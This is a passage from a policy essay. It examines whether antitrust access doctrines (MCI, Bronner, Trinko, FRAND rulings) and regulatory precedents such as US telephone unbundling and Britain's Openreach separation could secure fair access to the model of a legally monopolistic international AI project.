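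Most of the other case law concerns standard-essential patents, which anyone following a technical standard such as Wi-Fi or 4G has to use. Their owners typically promise the standards body to license them on FRAND terms. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015) the Court of Justice set out a negotiating procedure for an owner that wants to block a manufacturer's sales. The owner must first notify the manufacturer of the infringement and, once the manufacturer says it is willing to take a licence, make a specific written offer. The manufacturer must then accept or promptly make a FRAND counter-offer.

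When negotiation fails, judges look for comparable deals. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each Xbox for its patents on a video standard, and another 2.25% for its Wi-Fi patents. Each demand comes to $4.50 on a $200 console. In *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013), a federal judge compared these demands with the rates of patent pools, in which many owners license together, and set royalties of about half a cent for video and 3.5 cents for Wi-Fi.

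An English judge did a similar calculation in *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2017). From past licences, he valued Ericsson's 4G patents at 0.80% of a handset's price. He valued Unwired Planet's portfolio at 7.69% of Ericsson's, which gave a rate of 0.80% × 7.69%, or about 0.062%. As a check, he calculated that all owners of 4G patents would together collect 8.8% of the price if they charged in proportion. The UK Supreme Court upheld his ruling in 2020, adding that "non-discriminatory" does not entitle every licensee to the lowest price anyone has paid.

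These methods would work poorly for the project. Checking a price against the total paid to all owners makes sense only if there are many owners. Comparable deals would exist at first, since AI developers compete on price today, but they would quickly become outdated after the ban. The tribunal would eventually have to work from the project's costs. The US telephone regulator did this when it interpreted "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" in the 1996 Act as a price based on long-run incremental cost, which is roughly the extra cost of supplying the service over a period long enough to replace the equipment. If the treaty required only "reasonable" prices, downstream firms might pay several times a reasonable price for years before anyone settled what the word meant.

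### The two tests applied to AI models

| Condition | Several competing developers, as today | A project whose rivals the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| *MCI* 1: a monopolist controls the facility | Not met | Met, unless smaller lawful models are good substitutes |
| *MCI* 2: a competitor cannot duplicate it | Few firms could train a frontier model, but most can switch supplier | Met, because duplication is illegal |
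| *MCI* 3: the monopolist denies it to a competitor | Possible when a developer also sells applications | Not met if the project stays out of applications |
| *MCI* 4: access is feasible | Usually met | Often disputed on security grounds |
| *Bronner*: the input is indispensable | Not met | Met for products that need the newest model |
| *Bronner*: refusal would eliminate all competition from the firm asking | Not met | Likely met only where the project or its affiliate sells a rival product |
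| *Bronner*: no objective justification | Depends on the case | Often disputed on security grounds |

A firm that lost access to one developer's model today would have little chance under either test, because it could buy a similar model elsewhere. *Android Auto* would not help, because the supplier must still be dominant. The firm might argue that it was locked in because it had built its product around one model. In 1992 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from companies that repaired Kodak copiers and could not get Kodak parts. But a firm can usually move its software to another model with some rewriting and testing, whereas a copier cannot run on another maker's parts.

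Bronner failed because it did not prove that duplication was uneconomic. A firm seeking access to the project's model would not have to prove this, because the law would forbid duplication. It would still have to show that smaller models were inadequate, and if it had done well with an older model, that success might be used against it.

The most surprising obstacle is that the excluded firm must be a competitor. If the project only trained models and sold them wholesale, as the Pre-Training Project would, application companies would be its customers, not its competitors. Keeping the project out of applications would therefore deprive those customers of their best legal claim. European law is less strict on this point. Under *Android Auto*, the dominant company need only be capable of supplying a competing product, and EU law separately forbids unfair prices and discrimination between customers.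 In the United States, by contrast, charging monopoly prices is not in itself unlawful (*Trinko*).

The project could also offer access on terms that no application business could survive, instead of refusing it outright. Separate rules on margin squeezes partly cover such terms.

Security would be the project's best defence for refusing a customer. In an ordinary case, a judge can test whether a security worry is genuine by looking at how the company treats similar customers. But the project might say that its reasons were secret and that governments had agreed on them. A judge would then find it hard to tell whether the project had refused a customer because its product could help build a weapon or because the customer had annoyed a member state.

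*Terminal Railroad* might be a more useful precedent than *MCI*. In a footnote to *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that joint action by several companies raises greater concerns than one company's refusal to deal. The Court added that the remedy is simpler, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms. Forethought's draft would admit very large companies as members. If those companies helped set terms that shut out smaller competitors, they would be rather like the St. Louis railroads. The comparison would be much weaker if they held only non-voting shares.

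All this assumes that competition law applies to the project, which is a separate question from whether the project is immune from suit. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not subject to antitrust law because it was part of the federal government. In *Eurocontrol* (1994) the Court of Justice held that an international air-traffic body was exercising public powers, not running a business. Selling API access looks much more like a business, but a project that had a security mission and sold access only as a side activity could try to rely on both cases.

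### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Guggenberger wants American courts to revive the essential-facilities doctrine for digital platforms. He notes that Democratic and Republican reports in the House of Representatives both endorsed access rights in 2020, and he regards the standard objections about economics, practicality and the entrenchment of monopolies as myths. The case for access is stronger for the project than for private platforms, because a court can break up a platform, but breaking up the project would defeat the purpose of having only one.

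The opposing tradition goes back to Phillip Areeda, the Harvard law professor who in 1989 called "essential facility" an epithet in need of limiting principles and proposed six. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, doubts that they helped. One confines the doctrine to very exceptional cases, and another largely restates it. Areeda also wanted a regulator to be available to supervise access, but after *Trinko* the presence of a regulator is a reason to reject the claim, so applying both Areeda's limit and the Court's would leave almost no cases where the doctrine applies.

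Nachbar's main objection is that the *MCI* test does not require the refusal to be anticompetitive. If a plaintiff can prove monopoly power and anticompetitive conduct, ordinary antitrust law already suffices, so the doctrine makes a difference only where the plaintiff cannot explain what was wrong with the refusal. He would keep mandatory access as a remedy for proven violations. This is a good argument about Apple or Amazon, but it would leave some firms that depend on the project without a remedy. The project might cut off a firm because of a diplomatic quarrel or an official's mistake. The firm would be ruined even though neither reason has anything to do with suppressing competition. It would need the kind of protection that customers of a public utility have.

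In his continuation of Areeda's treatise, Herbert Hovenkamp would allow a duty to deal with rivals only when a monopolist can supply itself with an input far superior to anything else available and no agency can effectively compel sharing. On that view, the project is a plausible candidate for such a duty if it sells applications and nobody regulates it.

Others think the Court trusted regulators too much. Jablon, Patel and Nurani (2013), in *Trinko and Credit Suisse Revisited*, argue that courts and agencies should share responsibility for competition in regulated industries. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticizes the ruling for leaving lower courts with "a minimalist enforcement agenda". These criticisms are especially strong for an international project, because its regulator would answer to the same governments that owned the project.

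In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, published in August 2024, six months before *Android Auto*, Zapata Sevilla argued for a strict standard for finding that a refusal to supply an AI model is abusive. He expects the market for the broadest and most capable models to concentrate, but thinks competition authorities underrate how much large technology companies need the prospect of profit, since their successes have to pay for failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. He would relax the indispensability condition and look mainly at the supplier's justification, finding an abuse only where the sole explanation for a refusal is to exclude competition. The project would almost never violate this standard, because it could nearly always give a security reason as well. His reasons for the standard also depend on companies competing to create new markets,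 and the project would have no competitors at the frontier.

### Does the investment objection hold for a public monopoly?

In *Trinko* the Court warned that forced sharing may discourage investment by both the monopolist, which has to share the results, and its rivals, which can use the monopolist's facility instead of building their own. The law would forbid the project's rivals from building their own frontier models, so cheap access could not discourage them from doing so. The project's own spending would depend mainly on governments, which would be paying largely for safety and national advantage and presumably would not stop because application companies got a fair price.

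The EU's General Court drew this distinction in 2020. Lithuania's state railway had torn up 19 kilometres of track leading to Latvia in 2008, after a refinery considered using a Latvian train operator. The railway argued that the Commission could fine it only if the *Bronner* conditions were met. The court disagreed, partly because the railway's dominance came from a state monopoly and public money had built the network, so there was no private investment to encourage. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2023, though chiefly because destroying a track differs from refusing access to it. Castillo de la Torre lists the case among those decided without *Bronner*. American law offers less support. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court mentioned that Verizon had once held an exclusive franchise but did not treat this as a reason to discount the objection.

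The objection would be stronger if the project raised private money, because companies would pay less for shares in it if a court could cut its prices. Very cheap access could also discourage firms from training the smaller models that remained legal. These are reasons to let the project earn a reasonable return, but not to let it refuse customers.

The Court's other worry was that judges would become "central planners" choosing prices and quantities. That worry would be harder to answer in the project's case than in Verizon's, because a judge would be setting terms for a product that changes every few months. A specialist regulator would be better placed to set them. The best-documented attempt at this began in 1996, when Congress put regulators in charge of the terms on which competitors could rent local telephone networks.

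## Telephone unbundling in the United States after 1996

Until the 1990s, American states typically allowed only one company to provide local telephone service in each area. Regulators considered local service a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the statute behind *Trinko*, ended these exclusive rights and required the existing companies (the incumbents) to help new competitors (the entrants). An entrant could connect its own network to the incumbent's, buy the incumbent's telephone service wholesale and resell it, or lease separate parts of the incumbent's network (unbundling). If the two companies could not agree on terms, either could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate.

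### A single wire or the whole platform

In August 1996 the FCC listed seven parts that incumbents had to lease. The two most important were the loop, the wire from a customer's premises to the local exchange, and the switch, which directs calls. The others were the box where the wire enters the building, the lines between exchanges, the signalling systems and databases, the software for orders and billing, and operator services.

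An entrant that leased only the loop needed its own switch. For each customer it won, a technician had to disconnect the wire from the incumbent's switch and attach it to the entrant's, a job called a hot cut. An entrant could instead lease all the parts already joined, a package known as the platform. A company with a call centre and a billing system could then offer local service without owning any network equipment.

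Resale gave customers much the same service as leasing the platform, but the entrant paid the retail price less a discount, so its price still included any profit or subsidy built into the retail price. States had long kept business rates above cost to hold down rates for homes and rural areas. An entrant that leased the platform paid only for the network parts, so it could undercut the incumbent's business rates without contributing to the subsidy, as the incumbents complained in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999).

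Congress left the FCC to decide which parts of the network to unbundle. The agency had to consider at least whether refusing access would "impair" an entrant's ability to provide its service and, for proprietary parts, whether access was "necessary". The FCC spent most of the next eight years in court over the meaning of "impair".

### Three ways to set the price

The FCC based the price of leased parts on total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. The price *w* is *c + k*, where *c* is the cost per line of supplying the part over a period long enough to replace the equipment, including depreciation and a return on capital, and *k* is a reasonable share of overheads. The regulator calculates these costs for a hypothetical network with the most efficient technology available and the cheapest layout, taking only the locations of the incumbent's exchanges as given. An incumbent that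 bought its switches before prices fell therefore cannot charge entrants for the difference.

For resale, Congress prescribed a retail-minus rule. The wholesale price is *w = p − a*, where *p* is the incumbent's retail price and *a* is the cost of marketing, billing and other work that the incumbent avoids by selling wholesale. The FCC suggested default discounts of 17% to 25%.

The efficient component pricing rule adds the owner's forgone profit to the cost of access. If each sale by the entrant replaces one by the owner, then *w = c + (p − c − r)*, where *r* is what the owner would have spent on retailing. This simplifies to *p − r*, which equals the retail-minus price if *a* and *r* are the same. The economist William Baumol and the lawyer J. Gregory Sidak, prominent supporters of the rule, wanted regulators to use it for leased parts as well.

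Suppose a line sells for $30 a month, the network behind it costs $12 plus $2 of overheads, and retailing costs the incumbent $5:

| Rule | Calculation | Wholesale price | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELRIC | 12 + 2 | $14 | The FCC and entrants such as WorldCom |
| Retail-minus | 30 − 5 | $25 | Congress, for resale only |
| Efficient component pricing | 12 + (30 − 12 − 5) | $25 | Baumol, Sidak and incumbents such as Qwest |

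An entrant that spends $6 on retailing would have total costs of $20 under TELRIC and could easily undercut the incumbent. Under the other two rules, its costs would be $31, and it would stay out. An entrant that spends only $4 could enter under any of the three rules.

Efficient component pricing therefore admits only entrants that do their own part of the work more cheaply than the owner, and it preserves the owner's margin. The FCC rejected it because existing retail prices were not based on cost and the rule could not move them towards competitive levels. Its supporters replied that the calculation could be updated as competition lowered retail prices. TELRIC encourages much more entry, including by firms that are no better at retailing than the incumbent, and it transfers much of the old margin to entrants and customers. TELRIC's critics worried that no firm would build a network it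 could lease so cheaply.

Many incumbents wanted prices based on what they had actually spent. The FCC objected that entrants would then have to pay for the incumbents' past mistakes. TELRIC was sometimes less harsh on incumbents than it sounds, because state commissions had considerable discretion over the inputs. New York's commission based its loop price on fibre-optic cable, although entrants argued that copper was cheaper for voice calls.

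### How the courts took the platform apart

In *Iowa Utilities Board*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to choose a pricing method and its rule that incumbents could not disconnect the parts of the platform before leasing them. But it struck down the list of seven parts because the FCC had treated any rise in cost or fall in quality as impairment and had ignored equipment that entrants could build or buy elsewhere. The Court observed that, under the FCC's reading, a company whose profits fell from 100% to 99% of its investment would be impaired.

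Justice Breyer agreed that the list went too far. He thought meaningful competition would probably emerge only in the parts of a business that competitors do not share. If they shared everything, including billing and sales staff, they would have little left to compete over.

The incumbents then challenged TELRIC itself. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002), using an example to show how low lease prices for some parts of a network can encourage entrants to build others. In the example, an entrant leases the loop and other bottleneck parts for $100 and builds a switch for $7 instead of leasing the incumbent's for $10, so it pays $107 in total rather than $110. If the bottleneck parts cost $110 to lease because the incumbent is inefficient, the entrant's total rises to $117 and it might never enter.

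The incumbents also argued that TELRIC would deprive them of much of their investment. They compared the $342 billion on their balance sheets with the $180 billion that an efficient new network would supposedly cost. The Court pointed out that depreciation reduced the first figure to $166 billion, and that the second left out some of the more advanced equipment the incumbents had to lease to competitors.

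The FCC had meanwhile adopted a second definition, under which an entrant was impaired if lack of access "materially diminishes" its ability to offer a service. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this definition too, because it did not distinguish the disadvantages newcomers face in any industry from those linked to natural monopoly, where duplicating equipment would be wasteful. The court also struck down a requirement to share the high-frequency part of a copper loop with broadband competitors, because the FCC had not properly considered competition from cable.

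In 2003 the FCC adopted its third definition, which depended on whether barriers were likely to make entry uneconomic. The agency found that entrants serving homes and small businesses needed the incumbents' switches, mainly because of the cost of hot cuts. That cost varied between places, so the FCC let state commissions make exceptions, for example where three competitors already had their own switches. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not delegate the decisions on exceptions to the states, and that its nationwide finding could not stand without the exceptions.

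That ruling effectively ended the platform. The FCC (2005) adopted replacement rules in December 2004 and released them the following February. Incumbents no longer had to lease switches for ordinary customers. Entrants could not add new platform lines, and they had twelve months to move existing customers, at $1 more per line each month. For high-capacity loops that incumbents no longer had to lease, the order (text in Light Reading) set a twelve-month transition at no less than 115% of the old rate. Twelve months is more notice than Forethought's draft treaty would give a firm before it lost access to a model, but it is short for a company that has to buy switches and reconnect every customer.

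### Which entrants survived

The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008) gives the figures below, in millions of lines at the end of each year. The incumbents reported the figures in the two columns for leased lines, and the entrants reported the rest. "Other own lines" is the entrants' total of own lines minus cable lines. The table omits resold lines.

| Year | Entrants' lines | Entrants' share | Leased platform | Leased loop only | Cable lines | Other own lines |
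|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8.2 | 4.3% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 2000 | 14.9 | 7.7% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 19.7 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 24.9 | 13.1% | 10.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 2003 | 29.8 | 16.3% | 15.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 2004 | 32.9 | 18.5% | 16.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 2005 | 31.4 | 17.9% | 10.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | 17.1% | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
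| 2007 | 28.7 | 18.1% | 5.5 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 3.3 |

Two changes affect the later figures. From June 2005 small companies also had to report, which raised the entrants' total. After incumbents bought the two largest entrants, the FCC counted those entrants' lines in their buyers' territories as incumbents' lines, which lowered the entrants' total.

The bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002 barely show in the table, because the total number of lines kept growing. ICG filed for bankruptcy in November 2000, followed in 2001 by NorthPoint, Winstar, Teligent, Rhythms and Covad, and in 2002 by McLeodUSA, XO and WorldCom. WorldCom's collapse followed an accounting fraud. Most of the others had borrowed heavily to build networks before they had enough customers, and could not raise more money when the stock-market boom ended. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad leased loops and added their own broadband equipment,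 but still went bankrupt. NorthPoint shut down its network in March 2001, cutting off about 100,000 lines.

Bankruptcy usually wiped out the shareholders, but many of the networks kept operating. Covad reorganised and stayed in business, and Verizon paid about $1.8 billion for XO's fibre business in 2017. Companies that owned no network had much less to sell or reorganise around.

Firms that relied on the platform did badly once they lost the right to lease it. Platform lines peaked at 17.1 million in June 2004 and had fallen 68% by the end of 2007. The largest of these firms were AT&T, which had given up its local networks in 1984, and MCI (formerly WorldCom). In July 2004, four months after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, AT&T announced that it would stop seeking new residential customers. SBC, a local incumbent, bought AT&T in 2005 and adopted its name, and Verizon bought MCI in early 2006.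 Of the smaller platform companies, Talk America sold itself to Cavalier, a rival with its own network, and Trinsic went bankrupt in 2007.

Ordinary resale had declined earlier, as many entrants moved to the cheaper platform. Incumbents supplied 5.4 million resold lines at the end of 2000 and 1.5 million at the end of 2007.

Entrants that leased only loops kept about four million lines throughout. Owning their switches may have protected them, but so may keeping the right to lease the loops, which they could not build. Many of them also served businesses, which paid more than households. The cable companies, which did not need the incumbents' loops, more than doubled their lines between 2004 and 2007.

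The market for local lines was also shrinking, from 192 million lines at the end of 2000 to 158 million at the end of 2007, when there were 249 million mobile subscriptions. Even an entrant with secure access would have been selling a product that many customers were giving up.

### Did cheap leases discourage building?

The entrants' best evidence was that they had invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, a figure the incumbents did not dispute in *Verizon*. The incumbents invested over $100 billion in the same period. The Court took this as a sign that competition gives incumbents a reason to improve their networks, though it admitted that another pricing rule might have produced even more investment. But there were only 2.8 million platform lines at the end of 2000, so these figures are weak evidence of the platform's effect at its height. The investment also took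 place during a stock-market boom, when telecommunications companies could easily raise money.

Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004), in *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment*, compared American states between 2000 and 2003. According to Bourreau, Doğan and Manant (2010), in *A critical review of the "ladder of investment" approach*, the study found that entrants' own lines grew faster where leasing was expensive relative to building. Comparing states is better than comparing years because the crash hit every state, but states with high lease prices may have differed in other ways.

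In *The Effects of Bargain Wholesale Prices on Local Telephone Competition*, Pociask blamed low lease prices for a 40% fall in the industry's investment over two years. This explanation is much less convincing, because the fall coincided with the collapse of the boom, which would have cut investment whatever leases cost.

Hazlett's *Rivalrous Telecommunications Networks With and Without Mandatory Sharing* reports that cable companies, which already had wires into homes, expanded their telephone service more slowly as the platform grew and faster after it ended. The FCC's figures fit this pattern. Cable companies added 1.1 million telephone lines in 2001 but only 0.2 million in 2003 and 0.4 million in 2004, then about 1.4 million in 2005 and 1.7 million in 2006. But technology for carrying calls over the internet also matured around 2004 and made it much cheaper for cable companies to offer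 telephone service, so the end of the platform was probably only part of the reason for the faster growth.

The other lines that entrants owned may be better evidence. These grew only from 4.1 million to 4.8 million between the end of 2000 and the end of 2004, while the lines entrants leased grew from 5.5 million to 19.0 million. Some companies may have been leasing to build a customer base before investing, but by 2004 there was little sign that many had moved to their own wires. The platform probably discouraged entrants from building their own lines, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the crash's.

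### The ladder of investment

In a 2001 report to the European Commission, the economist Martin Cave proposed that entrants start by renting almost everything and gradually build more of their own network. This approach, which became known as the ladder of investment, was meant to bring both early competition and later investment.

*Investment incentives and local loop prices* (Cave 2005) describes five points at which a broadband entrant can buy access. At the first, the entrant resells the incumbent's finished product. It then adds its own connection to the internet, its own lines back from the local exchange, and finally its own equipment in the exchange, so that it rents only the loop. The regulator starts with low prices for the parts that are hard to copy, and raises them once entrants have enough customers to make copying feasible. Cave's *Encouraging infrastructure competition via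 the ladder of investment* adds methods for judging how easily entrants could copy each part.

Renting can be profitable enough to discourage an entrant from building its own network. Suppose the entrant earns *R* a year by renting and would earn *B* a year with its own network, which would cost *K* a year. It will build only if *B − K* is greater than *R*. Cheap access increases *R*, which makes building less attractive. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the new network's profits would replace profits the firm already has.

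Cave proposed raising the access price over time or announcing a date after which the incumbent would no longer have to provide access. Bourreau and colleagues accept that a rising price might work, but they doubt that a fixed date would. If the incumbent fears a rival network, it may voluntarily keep offering cheap access after the duty ends to discourage the entrant from ever building one.

Most statistical tests count against the ladder of investment theory. Among those Bourreau and colleagues review, a study of 180 telecommunications firms in 25 European countries from 1997 to 2006 found that rules favouring entry discouraged entrants from investing in fixed networks. Another, covering 27 countries from 2002 to 2006, found that a 10% cut in the price of leasing a loop reduced the share of entrants' lines that ran on their own networks by 18%. A third, covering 12 countries from 2005 to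 2007, found only two, France and Spain, where entrants moved up the ladder as access prices rose.

Bourreau and colleagues, whose work France Telecom partly funded, caution that these studies do not really test Cave's proposal. It is unclear whether any of the countries raised prices or withdrew access as he recommended. The studies show what tends to happen when access is cheap and nothing pushes entrants to build more of their own networks.

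European regulators were more enthusiastic. In 2005 their joint body, the ERG, credited the ladder with increasing broadband competition and found that countries where entrants had larger market shares tended to have more broadband subscribers. That does not necessarily mean those countries had more networks. Cave (2014) concluded more modestly in *The ladder of investment in Europe, in retrospect and prospect* that the approach "probably conferred benefits" compared with the most likely alternative.

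The United States did not follow Cave's plan either. The FCC had described leasing as partly transitional, but it set no schedule of rising prices, and the platform ended when the agency lost in court. *Irrational Expectations* examines three cases in which regulators removed an unbundling duty. In the first, it found that entrants' investment changed abruptly around the date of removal instead of climbing steadily. This suggests that some entrants can build when they have to, but many that relied on the American platform did not, or could not in time.

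### When the law forbids the last rung

The ladder is meant for parts of a network that entrants cannot copy at first but might copy later. Under a ban on private frontier training, downstream firms could not copy the project's model, however rich and skilled they became. Raising the access price over time would therefore charge them more without leading them to build their own, and ending access on a set date would close the businesses that needed it. This makes the case for a permanent price based on cost much stronger than it was for telephone switches.

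The ban would also remove a source of bargaining power for customers. An incumbent telephone company had reason to offer a large customer good terms if that customer might otherwise build its own network. The project would not risk losing customers to a new frontier developer. It could lose them only to smaller models, so those models would give buyers some bargaining power even if they rarely used them.

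Downstream firms could still own their software, customer records and test data, and train models below the legal threshold, much as an entrant could own the switch and lease the loop. Breyer's point about shared parts applies here, because a firm that only resold the project's model would offer little that its competitors could not copy. But even a firm that built everything the law allowed would remain as dependent on the project as the loop-leasing companies were on the incumbents. Those companies kept their customers partly because regulators never ended their access to the loop.

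A right of access would therefore have to last longer than the platform did. The FCC's definition of "impair" changed twice in seven years, and companies invested under rules that the courts later overturned. Treaty drafters could avoid some of this by naming the models that the project must supply, instead of letting a regulator decide which ones firms need. Cost-based prices also don't remove the incentive for an owner with its own retail business to serve its rivals slowly and badly, so the drafters would have to address that too. Britain's regulator tried to do so in 2005 by separating the incumbent's network from its retail business.

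## How Britain separated Openreach from BT's retail business

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owns the copper lines to almost every home. The government privatised BT in 1984 without separating the lines from the business that sold calls, and later broadband, over them. Cable reached about half of homes, but the cable company did not have to share its network. Most other firms that wanted to sell broadband therefore had to rent BT's lines while competing with its retail arm. In 2005 BT faced a competition inquiry that could have broken it up. It avoided the inquiry by promising the regulator, Ofcom, to run the lines as a separate division, which it named Openreach.

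### Late orders and rejected addresses

Ofcom's *Notice under Section 155(1) of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2005) examined five wholesale products that affected about 87% of retail fixed-line revenue. When rivals first asked for many of these products, BT replied that nobody needed them. The regulator often had to order BT to supply a product and then specify the design in detail.

Rivals often got a worse service from BT than its retail arm did. BT rejected many of their orders because the customer's address did not exactly match its database, which the retail arm could consult but rivals could not. Rivals had to forecast their demand and could pay a penalty if they got it wrong. BT sometimes offered its retail arm faster repairs. In November 1999 the regulator ordered BT to unbundle its local lines, but five and a half years later an official adjudicator was still working with BT on problems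 with the product.

Non-discrimination rules already existed, but Ofcom thought they worked badly when BT gave rivals poor service. A regulator can check prices more easily than it can tell whether a company delivered an order late on purpose. Many of the problems were also too small to matter individually, and BT could shift its favouritism to another product while the regulator investigated. Ofcom said only that it suspected BT of restricting competition, and because the case was settled, Ofcom never had to prove this.

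An AI developer that sells both a model and applications could favour its own applications in similar ways. It might give them a new version of the model a month early, or let them send more requests per minute.

### The same product through the same systems

Ofcom's *Strategic Review of Telecommunications* reports that 90% of the companies and organisations Ofcom consulted, including BT, wanted equal access rather than a break-up. In September 2005 Ofcom accepted BT's promises, known as undertakings, according to its *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005).

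BT's central promise was equivalence of inputs. For listed wholesale products, it had to supply its retail arm and its rivals with the same product at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same systems. This is stricter than an ordinary duty not to discriminate, which may let a network owner keep a private ordering system if the results are comparable. Under equivalence of inputs, a bad ordering system delays the owner's customers too. An AI developer under this rule would have to run its own coding assistant on the public API, with the same model version, token price and usage limits as everyone else.

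Openreach controlled the lines to homes and the links from local exchanges back to the main network. Its chief executive reported to the head of BT but did not sit on BT's operating committee. Openreach's managers worked in separate buildings, and their bonuses depended on Openreach's results. BT also promised not to launch retail products on its planned new network until rivals could buy a wholesale version. An Equality of Access Board checked compliance and reported to Ofcom. Most of its members were independent, but a BT director chaired it. Ofcom had to go to the High Court to enforce the undertakings and could not fine BT for breaking them.

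BT did not create a separate division in Northern Ireland, where its operation was small, but equivalence of inputs and the board's supervision still applied there. More than a decade later, Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) found that service in Northern Ireland compared well with Openreach's in the rest of the country. This is weak evidence from one small region, but it suggests that having BT and its rivals use the same inputs may matter more than creating a separate division.

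### Faster broadband, but equally poor service

*Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) is the most detailed study of what followed. The table uses its national figures for the end of each year. The last column is the unbundled share multiplied by the total number of broadband lines.

| Year | BT's retail arm | Entrants reselling BT's broadband | Entrants using unbundled lines | Cable | Unbundled lines |
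|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 2.2% | 30.8% | 0.2 million |
| 2007 | 26.3% | 24.2% | 25.4% | 24.0% | 4.0 million |
| 2009 | 24.7% | 15.3% | 37.7% | 22.4% | 6.7 million |

Entrants that relied on BT's network raised their combined share from 43% to 53%, mostly by taking share from cable. They also moved up a rung on Cave's ladder of investment. Instead of reselling BT's broadband, they installed their own equipment in its exchanges, at a cost of about £100,000 per exchange, though they still rented the line to the home.

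Nardotto and colleagues had quarterly data on all 5,587 BT exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009, and their main analysis covers about 4,300 of them in England and Wales. They compared the change in broadband take-up at exchanges where entrants installed equipment with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between places. As a check, they predicted entry from an exchange's size and its distance from the main network, which affect how profitable entry is but presumably not the share of households that want broadband.

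At first, entry through unbundling raised broadband take-up by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect faded and had turned negative by 2009. Unbundling therefore seems mainly to have brought broadband sooner to people who would have bought it anyway. Competition from cable raised take-up by about two points throughout.

The effect on speed was clearer. In about a million speed tests from 2009, entrants with their own equipment were on average 19% faster than BT, after adjustment for distance from the exchange and other differences. Entrants that resold BT's broadband were 17% slower than BT. BT did not offer higher speeds where entrants had arrived. The entrants improved the parts of the service they controlled, which gives AI firms a reason to seek fine-tuning rights or model weights and not just API access.

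The study compares exchanges with and without entrants, but equivalence of inputs applied at all of them, so it cannot show how much of the growth was due to Openreach. Rapidly rising demand for broadband also helped, as did Ofcom's cap on the rent for an unbundled line, which was based on BT's costs, as Comms Business reported in *Ofcom Set Max BT LLU Price*.

The average price of a home broadband package fell by 40% in real terms between 2004 and 2014, according to Ofcom's *Strategic Review of Digital Communications* (2015). Cheaper technology probably explains part of the fall. Service was more disappointing. Ofcom had hoped that BT would improve Openreach's service because any failings would also hurt BT's own customers, but the regulator too often found "equally poor service being delivered to all downstream providers". In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused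 contract terms to reduce the compensation it owed other companies for installing business lines late.

Equal access let the entrants compete, but it did not guarantee them a profitable product. Orange handed its unbundled lines back to BT in 2010 after operational problems. O2 sold its home broadband business in 2013 to Sky, which could sell broadband together with its satellite television. TalkTalk, which competed mainly on price, left the stock market in 2021 and had to refinance heavy debts in 2024.

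### Who decided what Openreach built

Equivalence of inputs applied to the products Openreach sold, but BT's board still decided what Openreach would build. According to Ofcom's *Making communications work for everyone* (2016), the board approved Openreach's annual plan and every investment above £75 million. Openreach's capital budget was about £1 billion a year.

BT had chosen to run fibre to street cabinets and keep the copper from there to the home. Vodafone complained that BT had hardly discussed this decision with its wholesale customers. The decision mattered to them because they had to use BT's electronics as well as its lines to sell the faster service, which gave them less opportunity to improve their own service. In January 2015 BT announced its next upgrade, and the technology it would use, before consulting the industry.

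Sky and TalkTalk called for a complete break-up, as Engadget's *Ofcom invites suggestions on how to handle BT and Openreach* (2015) reported. The cable company Virgin Media (2016) argued that even separating Openreach would discourage investment in networks. Virgin Media had built its own network, so it had less to gain from better access to BT's.

Ofcom chose to make Openreach a legally separate subsidiary of BT, and BT agreed in March 2017. Openreach would have its own, mostly independent board and a duty to treat all customers equally. It would consult them on large investments and keep part of that consultation secret from the rest of BT (HSF Kramer's *Openreach to legally separate from BT* (2017)). BT kept ownership of the network (Digital Look's *BT and Ofcom agree legal separation of Openreach, 'bullet dodged' analysts say*). The main arrangements took effect in April 2018, although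 about 32,000 staff had yet to transfer (Ofcom's *Progress on delivering a more independent Openreach* (2018)). Ofcom set up a unit to monitor compliance and kept open the option of a full break-up.

Investment in fibre then rose sharply. Fibre all the way to the home was available to about 3% of British homes in 2017 and 69% in 2024. Legal separation may have helped, but Ofcom had also made it easier for rivals to run fibre through BT's underground ducts and along its poles. CityFibre and dozens of smaller companies were building networks, so Openreach risked losing customers for good if it waited. The AI project would not face this risk, because as a monopoly it would have no rivals.

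### Margin squeeze in Europe and America

Charging everyone the same wholesale price does not prevent a margin squeeze, because what BT's retail arm pays Openreach stays inside BT. Suppose a line costs BT £8 a month to provide, the wholesale price is £15, retailing costs £6 and customers pay £20. BT's retail arm and an equally efficient rival both lose £1 a month. BT as a whole still earns £6, because it makes £7 on the wholesale sale, but the rival eventually goes out of business.

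Ofcom recognised the problem in its 2015 review. To encourage investment, it had let BT set the wholesale price of faster broadband, but it required a sufficient gap between that price and BT's retail price.

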